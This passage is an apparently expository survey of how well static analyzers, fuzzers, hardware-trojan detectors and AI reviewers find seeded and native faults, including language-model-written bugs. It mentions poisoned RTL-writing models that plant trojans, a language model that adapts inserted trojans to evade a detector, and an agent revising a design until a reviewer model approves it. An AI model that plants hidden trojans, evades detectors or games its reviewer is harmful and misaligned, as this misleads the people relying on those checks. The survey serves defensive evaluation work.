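A tester can avoid injection by using only native faults from public records. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 192 recorded vulnerabilities in 27 programs with 1.15 million lines of code. Five of the analyzers were free, and the sixth was an unnamed commercial tool.

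Public records often don't give the exact line of a fault, so Lipp and colleagues scored the tools by function, using four rules. The loosest counted a vulnerability as found if the tool gave any warning in at least one affected function. The strictest required a warning of the right class in every affected function. The commercial tool found the most vulnerabilities under every rule, but its recall fell from 53% under the loosest to 20% under the strictest.

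Using several tools together reduced the share of vulnerabilities missed to between 30% and 69%, but it also produced more warnings. The best combination flagged 15 percentage points more functions than the commercial tool, and about twice as many as CodeQL, one of the free tools. CodeQL had flagged slightly more functions than the commercial tool, so these figures imply that the combination flagged roughly 30% of all functions. Flagging 30% of functions at random would find about 30% of the vulnerabilities under the loosest rule, or more, since some affect several functions. The combination did better, finding 70%, but some of those finds could be luck.

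The tools' scores also reflect failures to finish. CodeQL produced no results for Binutils, a set of programs for handling compiled code, after more than two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as misses. This is fair for a user who wants to check Binutils, but it may understate CodeQL's ability to recognize faults.

Recall was lower than in many tests on artificial programs. Infer, another of the free tools, had found an average of 79% of the flaws in four Juliet categories in an earlier study, but was among the three weakest tools on real vulnerabilities. Recall was lower still in earlier work that Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) cite in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*. Static analyzers in that work found only 4.5% of the real faults in Defects4J, a collection of recorded bugs in Java programs. Many of those bugs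 are departures from what a particular program is supposed to do, and general tools have no rules for them.

Cui and colleagues also show why toolmakers can't rely on users to tell them what their tools miss. They collected 350 confirmed and fixed errors from the issue records of three popular analyzers. Of these, 270 were false alarms and 80 were misses. A user sees every false alarm, but learns of a miss only if the defect turns up some other way.

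Recorded vulnerabilities can understate the recall of an analyzer that developers ran before release, because the record may omit defects the analyzer already caught. Collections of past bugs can understate a popular fuzzer's recall for the same reason. Recall on the surviving defects may still be more relevant to an auditor, who usually gets a design after its maker has checked it.

### Fuzzers on native and injected bugs

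Of the 192 vulnerabilities that Lipp and colleagues used, 111 came from Magma, a test set for fuzzers. Magma's builders took bugs that developers had fixed and put them back into recent versions of the same programs, so a single version contains several native bugs that originally appeared in different versions. Lipp and colleagues saw no difference in the tools' performance between these programs and the ones that still had their original bugs. Moving an old bug into newer code therefore seems to do little harm to its realism, at least for static analyzers.

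In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Joshua Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on programs that contained 50 recorded native bugs as well as injected bugs, some of them from LAVA. The fuzzers found many of the injected bugs and none of the native ones. By the rule of three, all eight together would find at most about 6% of similar native bugs in the same computing time. The injected bugs may have been easier to find because they were much closer to the paths that fuzzers usually take through a program. Bugs from newer injectors were harder to find than those from older ones, but still easier than the native bugs.

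FixReverter, which Zenong Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, tries to make injected bugs more like native ones by undoing repairs. It searches a program for code that looks like a typical security fix, such as a condition that stops the program before an invalid memory access, and removes the protection. Zhang's team injected nearly 8,000 such changes into ten programs and ran five fuzzers, which triggered 219 of them, or about 3%. The fuzzers' recall may be higher, because FixReverter does not prove that each change causes a failure. As with EvilCoder, the removed check may have been unnecessary, so nobody knows how many of the remaining changes are real bugs that the fuzzers missed.

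## Hardware trojan benchmarks and tampered chips

The seeded faults in the trials described so far imitate accidents. A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip design or a manufactured chip, hidden so that the assessor will miss it. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) remark that "defects can be modeled but intention cannot." They name three parties who could insert a trojan: a supplier of ready-made design blocks, the company that assembles the blocks into a chip, and the factory.

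As of 2023, nobody had publicly reported a real hardware trojan attack (Krieg 2023, *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*). Every trojan in the tests below is therefore a seeded fault. Testers can't compare a detector's recall on seeded and native trojans, as NIST could with injected and native faults in Wireshark.

### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have two parts. The *trigger* waits for a rare condition, and the *payload* does the harm when that condition occurs.

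In a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, a trojan's trigger could compare all 64 input bits with one secret pattern and output 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The payload could be a single XOR gate that combines the trigger's output with the lowest bit of the sum. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so this one flips the sum bit only when the trigger outputs 1.

| Trigger | Correct bit | Bit the chip outputs |
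|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 2 to the power 64 possible inputs. A tester who tried a billion random ones would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including the secret pattern, and trying all of them at a billion per second would take 585 years. Hand-picked tests, such as adding zero or the largest possible number, don't help because an attacker avoids obvious values.

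The benchmark trojans that Shakya and colleagues describe vary widely in how likely they are to be triggered. The probability is about 1 in 6 million for one in a serial interface and about 6 in 10²³ for one in a network controller. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active, such as a wire widened to cause electrical interference.

### Where detectors look

Detectors work at three stages. At register-transfer level, they search the design's code for statements that almost never run. Shakya and colleagues measure this rarity by dividing the number of values a signal can take by the number that make the statement run, so a statement that runs for only one value of a 16-bit signal scores 65,536. Ordinary designs contain such statements too, and a standard test circuit without a trojan scored about 440,000. A detector that flagged every rare statement would therefore raise many false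 alarms.

Software then translates the code into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Detectors at this stage look for gates in unusual positions or wires that seldom change value. Here too, a network controller with 102,669 wires had 99 that almost never changed value, even before anyone added a trojan.

A detector can catch a trojan that the factory inserted only at the last stage, the finished chip. Engineers can photograph the chip's layers and compare them with the design. They can also measure delays, electric current or heat, since extra gates affect all of these. Most of these measurements need a chip known to be free of trojans for comparison. Manufacturing variation also makes chips of the same design differ slightly, which can hide a small trojan or make a sound chip look suspicious.

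### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

Researchers at first tested their detectors on trojans they had made themselves, so nobody could compare the results. Hassan Salmani, Mark Tehranipoor and colleagues built a common set of benchmarks, which they publish on the Trust-Hub website. To make a gate-level benchmark, they used software to find wires that rarely change and that ordinary tests can't easily check, then connected a trojan to them by hand. Each benchmark comes with documentation giving the trojan's exact location, and many also include a trojan-free version of the same design.

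The site had 91 benchmarks in 2017. Krieg counted 106 in 2023, in 17 classes of design. Two hosts, an encryption circuit and a serial interface called RS232, account for 53 of the 106.

Krieg checked whether the trojans in 83 of the benchmarks work as documented, do something malicious, stay hidden during design and testing, and survive the translation into gates. Only three benchmarks met all four requirements.

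One benchmark that failed, AES-T800, is supposed to leak an encryption key after it receives four particular inputs in order. When Krieg translated the design into gates and simulated it, the trigger fired immediately after a reset, without those inputs. The tampered version also has an extra output and five extra files, one named `Trojan_Trigger.v`. A language model reviewing this design could find the trojan from the file name alone, much as it could use the words "good" and "bad" in Juliet.

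By contrast, many of the gate-level trojans seem impossible to trigger. Krieg used a solver to search for inputs that would fire their triggers and found none in almost every case. These trojans are in effect equivalent mutants, so a tester should not penalize an assessor that runs the design for missing them.

Krieg disqualifies any benchmark that fails even one requirement. Nine of the RS232 benchmarks have working trojans and failed only because the original serial interface can't send data. The share of usable trojans is therefore higher than 3 in 83, at least for testers who only need a detector to recognize the malicious part.

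### Detectors that learn the host circuit

Many detectors are machine-learning models trained on some Trust-Hub gates and tested on others. If researchers split the gates at random, the training data includes most of each test circuit, so the model can score well by memorizing which gates belong to the original circuit.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this raises the scores. Their 16 netlists, made from five host circuits, contained 49,124 gates, of which 340 belonged to trojans. In the four hosts with more than one version, all but two of the 46,628 clean gates shared a name with a gate in another version. They trained the same models three times, changing only which gates they held back for testing. The table gives averages over the five hosts for two common kinds of model that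 combine many decision trees. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Gates held back for testing | Random forest: recall | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: recall | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates from all netlists | 85% | 0.91 | 94% | 0.95 |
| One whole netlist | 57% | 0.64 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Every version of one host | 39% | 0.46 | 55% | 0.46 |

Recall fell by about 40 percentage points or more when the host was new to the model. The bottom row is the relevant one for an auditor of a new design, because that design won't have been in the training data. The size of the drop on other chips is uncertain, since there were only five hosts and they differed greatly. The models found 92% to 100% of the trojan gates on one host, but only 11% to 20% on another. Even when recall is low, an engineer who follows up one flagged gate may discover the rest of the trojan.

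A model can also learn a benchmark author's habits. The data contained 30 half-adders (small circuits that add two bits), all in one trojan design, so a model could learn that half-adders are malicious. Removing this clue changed the F1 scores by less than 0.02, so it does not explain the drop.

A detector with high recall can also raise many false alarms. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) examines the published counts for an early detector by Hasegawa and colleagues, which had a reported recall of 82.6% on Trust-Hub. The detector flagged about half of the clean gates, and its precision was about 5%.

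### Automatic insertion

Software that inserts trojans can provide more variety than a fixed benchmark set. In 2018, Jonathan Cruz and colleagues presented such a tool in *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks*. The user chooses the type of trojan, how rarely its trigger fires, the number of trigger signals and the payload. The tool then generates the altered netlist and checks that the trojan is valid, which many hand-made trojans are not. A leading detector did poorly on the resulting benchmarks.

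Automatically inserted trojans are less realistic. Krieg left the automatically generated benchmarks on Trust-Hub out of his audit because their payloads alter random signals, whereas an attacker would have a purpose, such as obtaining a key. If the tool puts all the new trojans into the same few hosts, the problem that Xiao and colleagues found also remains.

### Planted processor bugs

Chip designers also plant bugs to test people and tools. In the Hack@DAC competitions, organizers put security bugs into an open-source chip design and teams compete to find them. A team's result depends on its members' skill and time as well as its tools, so it does not measure the recall of any one tool.

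*Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) tested processor fuzzers, which run generated programs on a simulated processor and check for wrong results. The researchers surveyed 177 real bugs in open-source processors, then wrote software to inject bugs with the same structure. Some are signal mix-ups, where the design uses the wrong signal or operand. Others are broken conditionals, such as a missing check on whether a program may perform an operation.

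The test set avoids two problems from earlier trials. *HiFuzz* (2026), a later fuzzer study that uses the set, explains that each faulty processor contains exactly one bug, so one bug can't hide another. The researchers also proved mathematically that each bug can change something visible to software. This rules out equivalent mutants, but it also excludes bugs that leak information only through timing or power use.

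In a study covered by Semiconductor Engineering's *Analysis of RISC-V CPU Fuzzers via Automatic Bug Injection* (2025), researchers injected bugs into three processors and ran recent fuzzers on them. According to the abstract quoted there, the fuzzers failed to reach large parts of the designs, often missed bugs and sometimes raised false alarms. Many fuzzers choose each new test program based on which parts of the circuit earlier ones exercised. *RISCover* (Thomas et al., 2025) cites the study's finding that simpler fuzzers without this information found bugs faster. A fuzzer's developers could therefore report better coverage of the circuit without improving the fuzzer's ability to find bugs.

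### Language models as detectors and sources of trojans

Some recent detectors use language models to analyze RTL code. *TrojanLoC* (2025) describes one that converts each module and each line of code into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Smaller models then use these numbers to predict whether the module contains a trojan, what type it is, and which lines it is on. Analyzing the code directly preserves information that translation into gates loses, since one statement can become thousands of gates.

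The system's developers built a set of more than 17,000 designs with four families of trojan to train and test it. The set is far larger than Trust-Hub, but its designs are not all independent tests because they share only four trojan families. To find out whether the detector recognizes unfamiliar trojans, a tester would have to hold back a whole family, as well as whole host designs, from training.

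Language models can also be a source of trojans. *RTLGuard* (2026) addresses the risk that a company uses an RTL-writing model which an outsider has trained on poisoned data. The company may have no way to verify the model's training history. The proposed defense retrains the suspect model with the help of a second one and tries to preserve its ability to write working code. An auditor of AI-written designs therefore can't assume that every defect is an accident. (Ordinary errors by AI generators, and how well AI reviewers find them, are the subject of later sections.)

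### Finding changed cells in photographs of chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and elsewhere tested whether microscope images can reveal tampering in real chips, using four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a "red team" altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A "blue team" then compared the files with images of the chips without knowing where the differences were.

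The comparison's basic units are *cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. The red team made ten random changes to the file for each chip. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, and in the other six it showed a different cell from the one on the chip. Precision is calculated from the counts.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
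|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Precision | 7% | 63% | 40% | 2% |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. About 7% of its reports were correct, even though it flagged only 0.015% of the unchanged cells. This low precision is tolerable because an engineer can check a few hundred images by hand. Imaging each chip took between 23 and 53 hours.

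All three misses were on the 28 nm chip. If misses were equally likely for each of the 24 replaced cells, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so something about that chip probably made detection harder. Recall on that chip's replaced cells is still very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88%.

The Bochum team suggested that better images might fix the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this by reanalyzing the same images. Their method locates the vias in each cell, vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It combines up to 50 images of each type of cell into a reference pattern, which removes most of the noise. They found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than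 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

The method found all 24 replacements, but it could not detect every possible replacement. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of equally wide cells with different functions and found identical via patterns in five pairs at 28 nm and one each at 90 nm and 40 nm. Most of these pairs consist of a cell and its logical opposite, such as one that passes a signal unchanged and one that reverses it. Better images of the same layer would not distinguish the cells in these pairs.

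The original detector has the same weakness. It found all six random replacements on the 90 nm chip. But when Dorschel and colleagues tested it on swaps between the ten most similar pairs of cells from that chip, one of its two matching techniques missed almost every swap, and the other began to improve only from the fifth pair.

To show that such swaps can do harm, Dorschel and colleagues altered two layouts of a small open-source processor. Changing three cells in one and two in the other disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected data. They did not manufacture either chip. These trojans have no trigger, so a test of the protection would expose them. Their claim that the changes are invisible is stronger for 28 nm than for 65 nm. At 65 nm, their method missed at most about a fifth of the swaps for eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half for the other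 two.

### Average recall and the worst case

A score on a suite is an average over types of fault, weighted by each type's share of the suite. For accidental faults, a tester can try to match these shares to those in real designs. But an attacker who knows the assessor's weaknesses will choose the type with the lowest recall. The worst-case recall is therefore the recall on that type, however rare it is in the suite.

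Suppose there are 100 possible changes to a chip, and a detector always finds 99 of them and always misses the other. A tester who draws 59 changes at random, with repeats allowed, has a 55% chance of seeing no misses. With no misses, the tester can claim at least 95% recall with 95% confidence, which is true because average recall is 99%. But an attacker who knows which change the detector misses succeeds every time. A larger random suite would measure average recall more precisely, but it would still be a poor measure of how well the detector works against this attacker.

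Attackers can also use software to search for trojans that a detector misses. *ATTRITION* (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error, to build trojans meant to escape both test inputs and electrical measurements of the chip. *TrojanGYM* (2026) uses a language model that inserts trojans into RTL code and can adapt its next attempt to the detector's response. Tests like these give a better idea of the worst case than a fixed suite does, but a failed search doesn't prove that no undetectable trojan exists. Average recall is more informative about an attacker who can't run the detector and has to guess.

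Dorschel and colleagues could go further because they limited the attacker to swapping cells of equal width from the same library, which left few enough swaps to check them all. After finding the five indistinguishable pairs at 28 nm, they redesigned the processor without the nine types of cell involved, which increased its area by only 0.013%. An attacker then has no cell in the design to replace with an identical-looking one. This improves the worst case without changing the detector, but it does not protect against other kinds of tampering.

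An AI agent can create a similar problem without malice. If it revises a design until a particular reviewer model approves it, a second review by that model will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining defects than the model's average recall suggests.

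## Experiments with faults written by language models

Language models can also write the faults for a test. Planting faults by hand is slow, and mutation tools mostly make small changes that ignore the code's purpose. *BugGen* (2025) presents a language-model system for putting bugs into RTL chip designs. It criticizes commercial mutation tools such as Synopsys's Certitude for producing trivial and redundant bugs unlike engineers' real mistakes. A language model can read the surrounding code and write a fault that fits it.

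The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a place in a working program, usually in a function that an existing test runs.
2. Ask a model to introduce a fault of a stated kind there.
3. Rebuild the program and run the test.
4. Keep the case if the test passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. Otherwise, show the model the output and let it try again.
5. Remove the clues, such as the test itself and any comments that mention the fault.

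### WitnessGym

*WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to build 1,300 cases from six Java projects, to test whether AI agents can confirm a reported bug. The agent receives the faulty program, the kind of bug and its location, and has to write a test that makes the program fail. Because the agent is given the location, the scores don't measure recall, but a tester could measure it by giving a reviewer the same programs without the location.

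The team adapted ten bug types from the rules of the static analyzer CodeQL. In one type, part of the program processes an item but doesn't add it to the total. In another, a programmer misspells the name of a method that should replace a standard one, so Java keeps using the standard one. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the faults, with up to three attempts at each. Automatic checks rejected changes that affected only formatting or test files, or that clearly did not match the requested type. About 63% of the candidates passed. The whole set cost about $16,500, or $13 per case, including failed attempts.

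An agent might recognize a fault that resembles one of CodeQL's public examples, so Claude Code also rewrote the code around each fault in 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. A step might move part of a calculation into a new function, pass values through an extra object, or make the fault occur only for rare inputs. After each step, the system reran the test and undid the step if the test no longer exposed the fault.

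The set is less varied than its size suggests. In 688 of the 1,300 cases, the fault reverses or weakens a condition that guards some code, and an ordinary mutation tool can easily reverse a condition. Qi and colleagues used this type so often to vary the surroundings while keeping the fault the same. The other nine types have 68 cases each. Some cases are variants of a single injected fault, so the 1,300 are not independent.

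### Faults that turn out not to be faults

Models write many faults that a tester can't use. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed counts for ACH, Meta's system for finding gaps in its apps' tests. ACH gives the model Llama 3.1 70B a piece of code, its tests and a past privacy bug, and prompts it to write a similar bug. If the existing tests miss the new bug, ACH prompts the model to write a test that catches it.

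ACH generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 (29%) compiled and passed the existing tests. Of these, 2,246 were identical to the original code. The team examined 381 altered mutants by hand and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original. Probably about half of the 9,095 therefore contained no fault.

In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model had only added a comment. One of these comments begins "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated", but the program still behaves the same. Such comments can mislead the part of ACH that uses the same model to recognize equivalent mutants. At first it caught only 47% of equivalent mutants, but a simple filter for added comments and identical copies raised this to 96%. An AI reviewer might also trust such a comment and report a bug that doesn't exist. If the answer list also counted it as a bug, the reviewer would get credit for finding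 it.

Foster and colleagues contrast their high share of equivalent mutants with the 10% to 15% typical of rule-based tools. This comparison overstates how often the model writes equivalent mutants, because ACH keeps only mutants that pass the existing tests, which removes many real faults but no equivalent mutants. The share also varies widely between studies. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates from 4% to 39%.

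*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared model-written and rule-based mutants without that filter. After duplicates were removed, 3.1% of the mutants from GPT-4o were equivalent, compared with 2.0% of those from Major, a rule-based tool. Mutants that did not compile were a bigger problem than equivalent ones.

### Closeness to real faults

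Wang and colleagues started from the repaired versions of 851 real Java bugs and had each tool mutate the code around the repair. They counted a real bug as matched if the tests that expose it also detected at least one of the tool's mutants. They also measured how similar the failures were. If a mutant makes a set of tests A fail and the real bug makes a set B fail, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

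A mutant that fails one of the four tests that the real bug fails, and no others, has a similarity of 1/√4 = 0.5. The table shows two rule-based tools and three ways of instructing DeepSeek-V3.

| | PIT (rules) | Major (rules) | BugFarm (model) | LLMorpheus (model) | LLMut (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 340,728 | 20,831 | 13,896 | 21,356 | 33,596 |
| Compiled | 100% | 97% | 78% | 68% | 78% |
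| Duplicates | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Real bugs matched | 40% | 67% | 59% | 69% | 91% |
| Average similarity | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

LLMut, the researchers' own method, came closest to the real bugs by a wide margin. It gives the model six examples of real bugs from another collection. BugFarm used the same model but matched fewer bugs than Major, so using a language model to write mutants does not by itself ensure a closer match. A tool that makes more mutants has more chances to match each bug, but PIT made ten times as many as LLMut and matched the fewest bugs.

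Some of these bugs may also have been in a model's training data, since 605 come from Defects4J, a public collection of older bugs. The other 246 come from programming contests held in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With LLMut's instructions, GPT-4o matched 90% of all 851 bugs. Even if it matched every bug in Defects4J, it must have matched about 65% of the newer ones, so memorization alone does not explain the result.

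These measures describe how faults behave when tests run them. As with classical mutants, they don't show how hard a fault is to find by reading the code.

### Whether the faults look real

Researchers who call planted faults realistic may mean that the faults look like real ones, occur in the same mix of types, or are equally hard to find.

Qi and colleagues tested whether their injected faults looked as realistic as historical bugs. They paired 700 of the faults with 700 historical bugs from the same projects, showed GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the changed lines in each pair, and asked which change looked more realistic. GPT-5.6-Terra picked the historical bug 51.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Both 90% confidence intervals lay between 45% and 55%, the range the researchers had chosen to count as equivalent to guessing.

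A judge that can't recognize any artificial code would also score 50%. To check for this, the team added needless functions or unnatural comments to 100 of the injected faults, and the two models picked the historical bug 92% and 84.5% of the time. The models can therefore detect crude signs of artificial code, but they may have missed subtler ones. When they judged single changes three times each, they gave inconsistent answers on about 60% of the changes. No human developers took part in the experiment.

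The researchers also chose historical bugs that matched the injected ones in size and, where possible, in kind. This makes the comparison of appearance fairer, but the result can't show whether injected faults have the same sizes or mix of kinds as historical bugs in general.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*. Their benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, has 65 cases in which an injected defect slows down a system of many cooperating services. People wrote all the defects, so the benchmark does not measure how well models write faults, but the same question about realism applies. The team had searched more than 10,000 recorded changes to such systems and found only 15 performance repairs it considered usable.

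Three experts tried to tell 12 injected defects from 12 natural ones, shown in random order, and were right 47.2% of the time. If each expert judged all 24, this is 34 correct answers out of 72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 59%. The true uncertainty is larger because the experts judged the same cases. A test of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers claim only that the injected defects showed no obvious signs of their origin. They state that the result does not establish that the two groups behave the same way or are equally hard to repair.

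### Why a realistic look does not mean equal difficulty

Someone judging a change sees exactly which lines differ, whereas a reviewer has to find those lines in a whole program. Suppose two faults each reverse one condition. The first makes a function called `isExpired` return true for items that have not expired. In the second, the correct direction of the condition depends on a rule in another file. Both changes look equally natural, but a reviewer can find the first by reading one function and needs the rule from the other file to find the second.

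WitnessGym's results show that a fault's difficulty can depend heavily on things that aren't visible in the changed lines. Among faults that reverse or weaken a guard condition, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, confirmed 80% when the original test ran at most 40 of the program's functions, but only 52% when it ran more than 120. Codex was confirming known bugs, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a reviewer, who has to find them.

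The same mix of kinds does not guarantee equal difficulty either. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate bugs as practice tasks for AI coding agents. In one method, they asked it to plant a subtle bug. In the other, they asked it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed.

Most of the deliberate bugs were of a few kinds, such as one part of a program unexpectedly changing data it shares with another. The instructions had suggested bugs like these, which probably explains the narrow range. When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the mix of accidental bugs was much closer to that of bugs from human developers. But the accidental bugs were harder to fix than the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks. Using the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the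 accidental bugs and 67% of those in SWE-bench Verified. The accidental bugs also came with much larger changes, averaging 4.2 files and a net 416 added lines, compared with 1.2 files and about 6 lines for SWE-bench Verified.

Human bugs are the wrong standard for an auditor of AI-written designs. The accidental bugs may be more relevant because an AI agent made them while trying to write correct code. However, their ground truth is weaker because a failing test shows that something in those 416 lines is wrong, but not which line. The list of faults may also be incomplete, as with recorded historical defects.

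Builders of training tasks can also set the difficulty themselves. *SWE-Hub* (2026) notes that a trivial fault, such as a flipped comparison, passes the failing-test check as easily as a complex one, so it uses a separate agent to write faults that involve several modules. *BuggyMLE* (2026) offers explicit control over the difficulty of faults in machine-learning code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent writes bugs and another tries to fix them. The bug-writing agent is penalized if the other always or never succeeds, and failed repairs are reused as new bugs.

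To match the difficulty of native defects with such controls, a tester would need to know the reviewer's recall on native defects, which the test is meant to measure. The tester can roughly estimate that recall from a small sample of native defects, then check whether recall on the seeded faults is similar.

### Faults that existing tests miss

Requiring each fault to make an existing test fail gives firm ground truth, because the failure proves that the fault changes the program's behavior. But this also excludes every fault that the tests miss, and most of the faults left in a finished program are ones its tests miss.

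Suppose a program could contain 100 faults, of which its tests expose 70. A reviewer finds 60% of those 70 and 20% of the other 30. The reviewer's recall would be 60% on a suite built by the usual procedure, but only 20% on faults in a program that has passed its tests.

For similar reasons, Qi and colleagues' WitnessGym also excludes tests that depend on timing or outside services, and bug types whose effects don't appear reliably, such as pure slowdowns. MicroPerf-Bench covers slowdowns, but only from defects that each slow the system by at least 20% on their own.

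ACH instead looks for faults that pass the existing tests, as do Charoosaei and colleagues with their rule-based mutants. These faults can stay hidden for a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues planted them at successive points in the histories of three Python projects, and by the end the developers' tests had detected only 14% to 30% of them.

When a seeded change passes every existing test, the tester still has to show that it is a fault. ACH uses a language model to write a new test that exposes the fault, but it produced only 571 tests from 4,660 mutants that it had judged not equivalent to the original code. Some of the remaining mutants were probably equivalent, and others may have been real faults that the model could not expose. If the tester drops all of them, the suite again loses some of the hardest faults.

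A tester could combine the two approaches by setting aside one existing test and keeping only faults that this test exposes and all the others miss. The failure of that test would be proof of the fault. This method would still leave out faults that no test in the project can expose.

### When the reviewer is related to the author

A model might detect the faults it plants on purpose unusually easily, because it can only plant faults it can recognize, and a reviewer built on the same model may recognize them too. Accidental faults could be unusually hard for the model to detect, since the misunderstanding that caused a fault could also keep the model from noticing it later. Models from the same developer may share some of these tendencies.

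WitnessGym, ACH and BugPilot did not test for this bias. In WitnessGym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed 59% of the faults it had written, second to GPT-5.4 with 69%, but this could simply reflect the two models' general ability. BugPilot allows a slightly better comparison because three models tried to fix both bugs from human developers and bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

| Share of bugs fixed | From human edits | Planted by Claude Sonnet 4 | Made by Claude Sonnet 4 by accident |
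|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 13% | 19% |

The results leave open whether a model has more trouble with its own faults. Claude Sonnet 4 lost a larger share of its successes than GPT-5 on both kinds of Claude-written bugs, which is consistent with that idea. But GPT-4o, which did not write the bugs either, lost an even larger share. The figures also measure repair, and a model can find a bug without being able to fix it.

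A direct test would have two models each write a set of faults and then review both sets. Suppose model A found 80% of its own faults and 60% of model B's. If B found the same percentage of each set, A's faults would be easier to find for both models. The test would show a bias toward a model's own faults only if the gap in recall between A's faults and B's were larger for A than for B. Until someone runs such a test, a tester can reduce the risk of this bias by using several unrelated models to write the faults and reporting the reviewer's recall separately for each model's faults.

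## Surveys of the defects in AI-generated code and hardware

Testers who want seeded faults to resemble the defects in AI-generated designs need to know what those defects are. Researchers have looked for defects that language models introduce without being asked to, both in code that models wrote for experiments and in code that developers accepted into public projects. They disagree about whether such code has more defects than human code, and most counted defects with static analyzers whose recall nobody had measured.

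### Early studies of security flaws

Pearce and colleagues (2022) tested GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, on 89 scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its completions. They built the scenarios around a public list of the 25 most dangerous CWE entries, so the figure applies to tasks with a known security risk, not to ordinary programming.

Perry and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, and more likely to believe that their code was secure. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, cite two contrary results. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in security between code written with and without an assistant, on tasks involving pointers and arrays in C. Asare and colleagues found that code written entirely by language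 models was about as secure as human code.

Fu and colleagues (2025) examined code that Copilot and similar tools had generated in public GitHub projects. They found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets, spread over 43 CWE entries, according to *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026). Fu's team did not compare these snippets with human code, so the figure can't show whether the AI code was worse.

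### The same functions written by people and by models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human and AI code written for the same tasks. They took 787,562 functions from public projects and gave language models only each function's description, name and parameters. They then ran static analyzers on the human and AI versions. Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy checked for general defects in Python, Java and C respectively, and Semgrep checked for security weaknesses in all three. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

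| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: functions with a defect warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Python: functions with a security warning | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: functions with a defect warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java: functions with a security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C: functions with a defect warning | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
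| C: functions with a security warning | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| C: high-severity security warnings | 13,565 | 5,941 | 11,491 | 6,580 |
| C: average lines per function | 26 | 15 | 7 | 13 |

In Python and Java, every model produced more functions with security warnings than people did, though Qwen2.5-Coder produced only slightly more in Python. For general defects, results varied by model, but the three models averaged 16% fewer warnings than people in Python and 13% fewer in Java. These averages, which come from the researchers' own totals, contradict a summary in which they describe AI defects as substantially more numerous than human ones in both languages.

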